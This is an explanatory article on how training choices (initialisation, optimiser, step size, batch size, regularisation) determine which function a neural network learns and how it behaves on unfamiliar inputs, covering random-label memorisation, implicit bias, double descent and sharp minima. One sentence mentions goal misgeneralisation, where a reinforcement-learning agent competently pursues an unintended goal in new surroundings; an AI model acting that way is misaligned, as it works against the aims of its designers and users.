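# Generalisation in machine learning: how training selects the algorithm a network learns, and how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs

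## What generalisation is and why training data do not settle it

In machine learning, *generalisation* is how a trained system behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A spam filter, for example, is trained on old emails but used to sort new ones. Medical classifiers, chatbots and game-playing agents are also trained on a finite set of examples and then used on different inputs.

A finite set of training examples never determines how a system will behave on other inputs, because many systems can give the same outputs on every training example and different outputs on a new input. Training produces only one of these systems, so something besides the examples partly determines which one. Much of the research on generalisation is an attempt to identify these other factors.

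### How training works

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called *weights*. One standard dataset, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 small photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as airplanes, cats or trucks. A network that classifies these photographs takes in the colour values of 32 by 32 pixels and outputs one of ten labels. Changing the weights generally changes the function from pictures to labels.

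The *training loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. *Gradient descent* lowers it in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most developers use *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD), where each step uses only a small random batch of examples. A rule for turning these calculations into weight changes is called an *optimiser*, and the best known alternative to SGD is Adam. Developers often add *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The initial weights and the order of the examples are usually random, and a number called the *seed* fixes these random draws. Two runs that differ only in seed therefore use the same recipe with different random draws.

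A low training loss might only mean that the network has stored the answers. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, called the *held-out test set*, and measure the network's accuracy on them.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *reinforcement learning*, the system takes actions, such as moves in a game, and receives a numerical reward rather than correct answers to copy. Training shifts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

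### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard theory for philosophers. The theory assumes that training examples and new cases come independently from one fixed probability distribution over inputs and labels. A classifier's *true risk* is the probability that it mislabels a random draw from that distribution. Its *training error* is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and the *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two. A held-out test set is a fresh sample from the same distribution, so the classifier's error on it is a fair estimate of its true risk.

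All of this concerns *in-distribution* generalisation, where new inputs come from the same source as the training data, with the same frequencies. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs come from a source that differs from the training data in some stated way, such as photographs taken in snow or retinal scans from a new model of camera. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective by definition does not determine OOD performance, because developers compute the objective only on in-distribution data.

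If two classifiers each mislabel at most 1% of in-distribution inputs, they can disagree on at most 2% of those inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. This limit does not hold out of distribution, where they may disagree on every input.

### Three points, many curves

The line y = x passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). So does the cubic y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3. Both fit the three points exactly, so checking those points again cannot distinguish them, but at x = 4 the line gives 4 and the cubic gives 10. Multiplying the product by a constant c gives a curve that still passes through the three points, and its value at x = 4 is 4 + 6c, which can be any number depending on c. A fourth measurement would rule out most of these curves, but a product with four factors would then give new curves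 that fit all four points.

Most people pick the line and, if asked why, say it is simpler. A fitting procedure needs some such preference built in, and the details of that preference affect the prediction. Suppose the procedure picks, among all cubics through the three points, the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, which is roughly the effect of very light weight decay on the coefficients. The curve with c ≈ −0.057 has the smallest sum, 0.38, compared with 1 for the line and 217 for the cubic above. It gives 3.66 at x = 4. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the fit uses high powers only as far as it needs them. If the penalty gets ten times heavier with each power, the same three points give 3.89 at x = 4.

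The same problem arises in models other than polynomials. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, begin with a textbook model of epidemics that has two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with 2 infectious days, but about 30% of the population is ill at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with under 5% at the peak of the second.

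D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs the copies performed almost identically, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's held-out accuracy did not predict how well it did. The seed mattered much less on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance.

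### Why every learner needs a bias

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, made the general argument in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. According to Gordon and Desjardins, he used the word "bias" for anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, apart from whether each one fits the examples.

A learner with no basis for preferring some labellings over others treats every labelling that fits the data as equally good. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. The learner has tasted six and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Four labellings of those two remain, and for each bowl, two of the four make it tasty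 and two do not, so a vote among them ties. The learner has memorised the six bowls but cannot predict the others. To break the tie, it needs a reason to favour some labellings, such as an assumption that only temperature matters, and the six tastings do not provide that reason.

Researchers now use the term *inductive bias* for whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error.

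In the oatmeal case, any guess about the two remaining bowls is entirely right under one of the four labellings, half right under two and entirely wrong under one, for an average error of 1/2. David Wolpert proved the general version, now known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). If all possible problems count equally, and algorithms are scored only on unseen inputs by a simple right-or-wrong measure, every learning algorithm has the same expected error. For example, cross-validation, which chooses whichever of several algorithms does best on held-back data, does no better on average over all problems than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the worst.

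The No Free Lunch theorems do not imply that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he does not advocate weighting all problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels already seen then carry no information about the rest. Typical problems under this weighting are also much less compressible than real ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data. At most one random string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, whereas real datasets compress heavily.

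Wolpert fairly replies that knowing the world's problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm, since performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems it meets. Goldblum and colleagues propose that neural networks match real data because the data are mostly of low complexity and networks favour low complexity too, even language models whose weights are still random.

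Researchers disagree about how far simplicity explains generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems link good generalisation to a small *class* of candidate functions, and that no theorem links it to the simplicity of the one function that training returns. Wilson relies on an older bound. For errors between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the true risk of a function h exceeds its training error by at most √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − δ, where P(h) is the weight assigned to h in advance. This bound holds for any P, so someone who had put high weight on a particular jagged function would get an equally good guarantee if that function fit the data equally well. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only where the true pattern is simple in the same sense, which depends on the world.

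A learner that suits its problem well will perform well on inputs from the training distribution, but it can still fail on inputs from a different one.

### Where a network's bias comes from

A model with a single weight can show the main sources. Suppose the model computes w^x for whole numbers x, and is trained on one example with input 2 and correct output 1. The squared error is (w² − 1)². Plotted against w, it is a curve shaped like a rounded W, with minima at w = −1 and w = 1 and a bump of height 1 between them at w = 0. This curve is the model's *loss landscape*, the training loss as a function of its weights. The landscape of a network with millions of weights can't be drawn, but the same terms apply, including *sharpness*, which is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum.

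Both minima have a loss of zero, but on input 3, w = 1 gives 1 and w = −1 gives −1. Their losses alone don't determine which one training finds.

- The initial weight can decide. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 goes from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.80, 0.92 and on towards 1. From −0.5 it makes the mirror-image trip to −1.
- So can the optimiser. From w = 1.6, a step size of 0.1 leads to 1. A step size of 0.2 carries the first step over the bump to −0.40, and training ends at −1.
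- The architecture can rule an answer out. A model that computes |w|^x has no way to output −1.
- Regularisation, meaning an added penalty such as weight decay, breaks some ties and leaves others alone. Weight decay penalises 1 and −1 equally, so here it settles nothing.
- More data can remove a solution altogether. Adding the example (3, 1) raises the loss at w = −1 and leaves it at zero for w = 1.

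Researchers use *implicit bias* for the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimiser and not from an explicit penalty.

In real networks these sources interact. For *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 with random initial weights of different scales. With plain SGD and a low learning rate (the step size), every setting reached at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged. Adam and two related optimisers cut it to between 4 and 5 points, and well-tuned SGD, with a larger learning rate, weight decay and some other standard additions, removed it entirely. These are small networks and in-distribution scores, but the results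 suggest that a network's bias depends on the whole training recipe, including the initialisation and optimiser settings, rather than on the architecture or SGD alone.

The order of the data is part of that recipe. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on handwritten digits, two classes at a time. The networks ended up worse on the early pairs, much more so with Adam than with another optimiser, Shampoo. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on forecasting from noisy financial data, reports that the optimiser determines which near-optimal function training selects even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

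Architecture is the oldest of these methods. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, reuse the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. Wilson calls this a restriction bias because it rules out some functions entirely, and contrasts it with soft biases, which only make some functions less favoured. Soft biases can be surprisingly strong. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which lack the built-in restriction, can after training treat shifted images even more consistently than convolutional networks do.

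### The algorithm a network learns

So far we have treated a network as a function, a table that pairs each input with an output. The *learned algorithm* is the procedure the trained network uses to compute the output from the input. This procedure is implicit in the arithmetic the network does with its trained weights, and nobody writes it down.

Different algorithms can compute the same function. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, a program can add them one at a time or compute n(n + 1)/2. The two methods agree for every n; for n = 100, both give 5,050. A program that looks up stored answers for n up to 100 matches them over that range but has no answer for n = 101. If the training examples stop at n = 100, all three programs fit them perfectly.

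Knowing the algorithm therefore lets a researcher predict behaviour on untried inputs. This is especially important in reinforcement learning, where an agent may earn full reward in training and then, in new surroundings, competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend (*goal misgeneralisation*). A test at n = 101 is enough to reveal the lookup table. But the running sum and the formula give the same output for every n, so finding out which of them a network uses requires examining its weights and intermediate values.

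## Networks that memorise random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image networks can memorise their training data, much like the lookup table in the previous section. When the labels are random, the usual training procedure produces a network that fits them but has learned nothing it can use on new pictures. With correct labels, the same procedure produces a network that classifies new photographs well.

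### The experiment

The researchers gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck", and it kept that label throughout training. Since the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, a network could only get them right by memorising them. The researchers trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other with three.

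| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularised | Test accuracy, true labels, unregularised | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
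| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Networks trained on random labels had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. Training them took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels, with the same learning rate schedule. The networks could also fit images of pure random noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can learn the real pattern in part of its data while memorising the rest.

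The result nearly holds at a larger scale too. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels, and its accuracy on new photographs was 0.11%.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation helps generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the table, "regularised" means weight decay for the plain networks, and weight decay plus random cropping of the pictures for the two convolutional networks. Switching these off lowered the convolutional networks' test accuracy by three to five points and the plain networks' by about a point or not at all. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation, since Inception and the plain networks still fit the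 random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay on, although AlexNet did not.

### Why capacity bounds give no guarantee

Classical theory explains generalisation by the limits of the *model class*, the set of functions an architecture can compute across all settings of its weights. If the class is too small to fit random labels, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern.

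*Rademacher complexity* turns this idea into a number. Take the n training inputs, toss a coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function h in the class that agrees best with the tosses. The complexity is the average of that best agreement over all possible tosses:

$$E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

A class with a single function scores 0, because that function matches half the tosses on average. A class that can fit every possible set of tosses scores 1.

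For problems with two labels, the standard bound is that, with high probability, a network's error rate on new inputs is at most its training error, plus the Rademacher complexity of its class, plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If the class can fit any labelling, the training error is 0 and the complexity is 1, so the bound is at least 100%. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound doesn't limit how many new inputs the network could mislabel.

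Correct labels don't improve the bound, because the complexity term depends only on the class and the inputs. So the small Inception network that classifies 86% of new photographs correctly gets the same guarantee as the copy that classifies 10% correctly. Two other measures have the same problem, because they don't depend on the labels either. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, and *uniform stability* measures how much the result can change when one training example is replaced.

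Networks other than Inception can also fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples that have d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels as in the experiment, this is 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has about 16 times as many weights.

A useful bound therefore has to depend on something that differs between the two runs, such as the labels or the function the network learns.

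### Which fit gradient descent finds

One explanation is that the optimiser chooses a good function from this enormous class. Linear models show how it could.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, x = (1, 2) with correct answer y = 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, so there are infinitely many solutions. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction.

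- Starting from (0, 0), it moves to (1, 2), which predicts 1 + 4 = 5.
- Starting from (2, −1), where the prediction is 0, it also has to add (1, 2), and it ends at (3, 1), which predicts 3 + 2 = 5.

On the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. The starting weights (2, −1) remain part of the second solution because training only adds a multiple of (1, 2), which is at right angles to them and can't cancel them. Starting from zero gives the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights (5 here, compared with 10 for the other). The same is true for any number of examples, because gradient descent from zero keeps the weights a linear combination of the training inputs, and the only perfect fit of that form is the one with the smallest norm.

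Minimising the norm can pick out one solution for a given set of features, but the size of the norm doesn't predict which features will generalise better. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a linear model on fixed features of the images. With no regularisation, the model misclassified 1.2% of the test digits. When they first applied a wavelet transform to the digits, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

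### Maximum margin

Classification differs from regression because the usual loss has no minimum. Logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the model's score for the correct label. It gets smaller as s grows but never reaches zero. If the data are *linearly separable*, meaning some linear classifier gets every example right, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. Scaling up the weights doesn't change any predicted label, so the classifier depends only on their direction.

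Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by roughly e^(−s), where s is its score, so an example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore determine almost the whole gradient. For any small enough step size, the limit is the same from every starting point, unlike in the regression example above.

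*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why a large margin helps with generalisation. Older theorems guarantee low error for classifiers with a large margin, even when infinitely many other directions fit the training data.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps the loss is proportional to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance, and halving it again takes a trillion steps in total.

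Soudry and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, error on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory predicts this rise, because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. A rise in held-out loss alone is therefore a bad reason to stop training. The evidence for a slowly improving margin is weaker. Most of the gain came in the first 400 passes, when the network was still making training errors. After that, error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, or about 20 photographs in 10,000.

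### Other optimisers choose other solutions

Suppose the input (1, 2) is now the only training example, with a positive label. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the direction (1, 2). A sign-based optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it moves them in the direction (1, 1). Both sets of weights classify this example correctly. On the new input (3, −2), the first gives a score of 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, so they assign opposite labels.

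Sign-based methods generally maximise a margin too, but they measure the size of the weights by the largest single weight (the *max-norm*) instead of by Euclidean length. Adam divides each gradient component by its recent typical size, so its steps are similar to sign steps. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to the maximum max-norm margin.

In practice, Adam adds a small constant ε to the divisor, by default 10⁻⁸ in the software library PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the divisor is almost constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that if the step size decays as 1/√t, Adam's updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², while the classifier is still close to the max-norm solution. Getting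 substantially closer to the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. For the default ε, log 1/ε is about 18 and 1/ε is 100 million. The theorem does not specify the exponent, but a run of ordinary length could easily end long before the classifier reaches the solution that the theory predicts for infinite training. The late move towards the Euclidean solution can make the classifier better or worse, depending on the data.

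Batch size can also affect which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, fed one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution instead of the max-norm one. Signum, a sign-based method with momentum, reaches the max-norm solution at any batch size.

The newest case is Muon, an optimiser that has attracted attention for training large language models. In its ideal form, Muon takes the gradient of each layer's weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions) to 1. Earlier work showed that this version maximises a margin based on the *spectral norm*, the largest singular value. Doing this exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial five times and adds a stabilising constant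 of 10⁻⁷.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that in linear classification with small enough steps, these shortcuts make practical Muon converge to the same solution as gradient descent rather than the spectral solution. The mechanism resembles Adam's. Late in training, the gradients are tiny compared with the constant, and the polynomial multiplies tiny inputs by an almost fixed number. Removing the constant doesn't necessarily restore the spectral solution, because a fixed number of rounds can lead to a direction that is optimal under neither measure.

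All of these theorems concern linear classifiers, and most describe the limit of very long training. But they show that an optimiser's name isn't enough to identify its implicit bias, since a constant of 10⁻⁷ can change which solution the optimiser approaches.

### Double descent

The choice among perfect fits also explains why test error often falls, then rises, then falls again as a model gets more parameters, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak usually comes near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit all the training data. The name dates from 2019, but Wilson traces the effect back at least to 1989.

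He reproduces it with a linear model whose input features are all noisy copies of the correct answer. A small version of this experiment is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 20 training examples, and the answers and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With d features, the least-squares fit has an average squared error on new examples of

$$\frac{19}{(1+d)(19-d)}\qquad\text{for } d\le 18$$

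With no features, the error is 1. It falls to 0.19 with nine features, then rises to 1 again with 18. With 19 features, the average error is infinite because some training sets produce enormous weights. With more than 20 features, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one with the smallest norm. The average error of that fit is roughly 0.05 with 40 features and 0.01 with 200.

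With 20 features, the only perfect fit reproduces every chance detail of the training data. With 200 there are many perfect fits, and the minimum-norm one spreads its weight over all the noisy copies, so much of the noise cancels out. Adding parameters helps here because each new feature carries information and the fitting rule selects the perfect fit with the smallest weights. If the extra features were useless, or the rule picked a perfect fit at random, we would have no reason to expect such a low error in the second descent.

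Wilson reports the same shape for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 as its layers get wider.

### Wilson's reply

The random-label paper concludes that researchers had not yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson disagrees and argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did."

Part of his case is that other models behave the same way. His degree-150 polynomial, which penalises higher powers more heavily, can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from similarity to the training examples, can fit CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still generalise reasonably well. Both models can represent a wide range of functions but have a *soft* preference for simple ones.

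Older bounds also already cover this situation. The bound in the previous section depends on P(h), the weight given in advance to the function that training returned, and not on the size of the function class. Wilson sets P(h) by compression, giving a network that fits in a file of C bits a weight of roughly 2^(−C). *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to a distribution over good solutions, which makes them tighter. He cites one that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

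For random labels, this bound passes the test that Rademacher complexity failed. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits on average under any code fixed in advance. With that many bits, the bound on the error is about 1.07, which guarantees nothing. That is the right result, since these networks mislabel 90% of new photographs. For true labels, a network with no training errors would have to compress to about 4,000 bits for the simple bound to guarantee an error of at most 16.6%. The weights of the small Inception network take up about 53 million bits at standard precision. The bound can therefore differ between the two cases, but it is informative only for a network that compresses extremely well.

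Wilson is therefore right that simplicity can be measured precisely and that the measure separates learning from memorising. However, the calculation starts from a trained network, so it can show that the network is simple but not why training found a simple one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. He suggests that such solutions take up most of the volume of good weight settings, so the biases of SGD can help but aren't necessary. Later sections test this claim.

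Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) stress in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a soft preference protects against overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem, a limit of this bound that the previous section noted.

### Memorisation in diffusion models

A classifier can memorise its training set and still do well on new inputs, but Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model can't. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise added to real images, and it generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The function with the lowest possible training loss pulls every noisy input back towards the training images, so a model that learned this function would produce near-exact copies of them.

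For a classifier, the question is which of the perfect fits training selects. But a diffusion model that fits its training data as well as possible only reproduces that data. A preference among equally good fits can't prevent this, so for the model to generalise, something has to keep training from reaching the minimum of the loss.

Marion and Wu think the main answer is already known. Two groups found in 2025 that the number of training steps before a model starts to memorise grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that holds at every scale, a model trained on a billion images would take almost 500,000 times as long to start memorising as one trained on 2,048, and developers stop training long before then. Large learning rates may also help prevent memorisation, because gradient descent with big steps can't settle into a very sharp minimum.

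Marion and Wu trained diffusion models with 3 million to 201 million weights on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They counted a generated image as memorised if a separate network rated it very similar to a training image. Larger datasets delayed memorisation and improved the best image quality. Larger models started memorising sooner, but they also produced better images before that point, which is hard to explain if diffusion models generalise because their capacity is limited.

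They also found a new kind of double descent, in which the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. The distances to the training images and to the test images followed the same pattern, so the rise wasn't ordinary overfitting. To test whether it happened because the model learns broad structure before fine detail, they separated the loss by noise level, but found no clear pattern. They didn't see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet. They leave open both its cause and the broader question of what a diffusion model learns before it starts to memorise.

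## Flat and sharp minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalise better when training ends in a *flat* minimum, where the loss stays almost constant as the weights move. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) summarise the argument in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. The weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits, and a model with a shorter description should generalise better.

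Suppose an error of δ in one weight raises the loss by ½aδ², where a is the curvature. To keep the rise below 0.005, the weight must be accurate to within 0.1 if a = 1, but to within 0.01 if a = 100. The sharper minimum therefore needs one more decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits, for that weight. If a flatter minimum saves bits in this way on many weights, Wilson's compression bound gives a stronger guarantee.

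To measure sharpness, researchers often start from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. At a minimum, its *eigenvalues* are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the *trace* is the sum of all of them. Another measure is the worst-case rise in loss within a ball of radius ρ around the weights w:

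$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)-L(w)$$

For a small ball around a minimum, this is about λρ²/2, so it ranks minima in the same order as the largest eigenvalue.

### The batch-size experiment

Keskar and colleagues used this idea to explain why networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They ran each network five times from different random starting weights and trained until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

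To measure sharpness, they let each weight x move by up to 0.001 × (|x| + 1), searched for the highest loss within those limits, and divided the rise in loss by one plus the original loss. The table gives the result as a percentage.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
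| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

All six networks reached sharper minima and lower test accuracy when trained with large batches than with small ones. Keskar and colleagues favour the explanation that noise in small-batch gradient estimates pushes the weights out of narrow basins but not wide ones.

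The direction of the effect fits this explanation better than its size does. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. In the deep CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose by a factor of only 33 and accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

Batch size affects the number of updates as well as the noise. One pass through 50,000 examples takes 196 updates with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. So large batches don't have to generalise worse, but this doesn't settle whether sharpness was why they did in the original experiment.

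### How the step size limits sharpness

Even without any noise, the step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle into. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½ax², with its minimum at x = 0. The gradient is ax, so a step of size η takes x to x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − ηa), and the error grows once ηa exceeds 2. With η = 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20:

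- With a = 5, the factor is 0.5, so the error halves at each step.
- With a = 15, the factor is −0.5. Each step overshoots the minimum, but the error still halves.
- With a = 25, the factor is −1.5, and an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4.

On a quadratic loss with many weights, gradient descent behaves this way independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue has to stay below 2/η. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, changes this limit. In its standard form, with the common setting of 0.9, it raises the limit from 20 to 38 when η = 0.1.

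A network's loss isn't quadratic, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training gets close to the limit of 2/η and doesn't diverge on reaching it. They used gradient descent on the full training set, with no batch noise, and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This eigenvalue tended to keep rising while it was below 2/η. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

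With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness reaches the stability limit of 2/η during training. In a small network trained with a step size of η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*.

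To check that the step size was limiting the sharpness, they trained a network at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and levelled off at the new limit. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved that, for a large region of starting points, the final sharpness is close to 2/η.

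With SGD, the sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. The step size is therefore a source of implicit bias towards flatter minima. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that this helps generalisation.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can become much sharper without changing its outputs. The argument uses the *ReLU*, a common unit that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels this exactly.

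Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by w₂, with both weights positive. If the only training example is input 1 with correct output 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, and both give the same output on every possible input. At any minimum of this loss, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2w_2^2 & 2\\ 2 & 2w_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

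The trace of the Hessian is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). At both points, one eigenvalue is zero because the loss doesn't change along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where the curvature is about ten times the limit for that step size. The step size selects a flatter minimum here, but this has no effect on generalisation.

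Dinh and colleagues proved that for networks like this, the connected region of low loss around any minimum has infinite volume, so measuring flatness by basin volume would make every minimum equally flat. A volume measure needs an extra rule about which weights to include.

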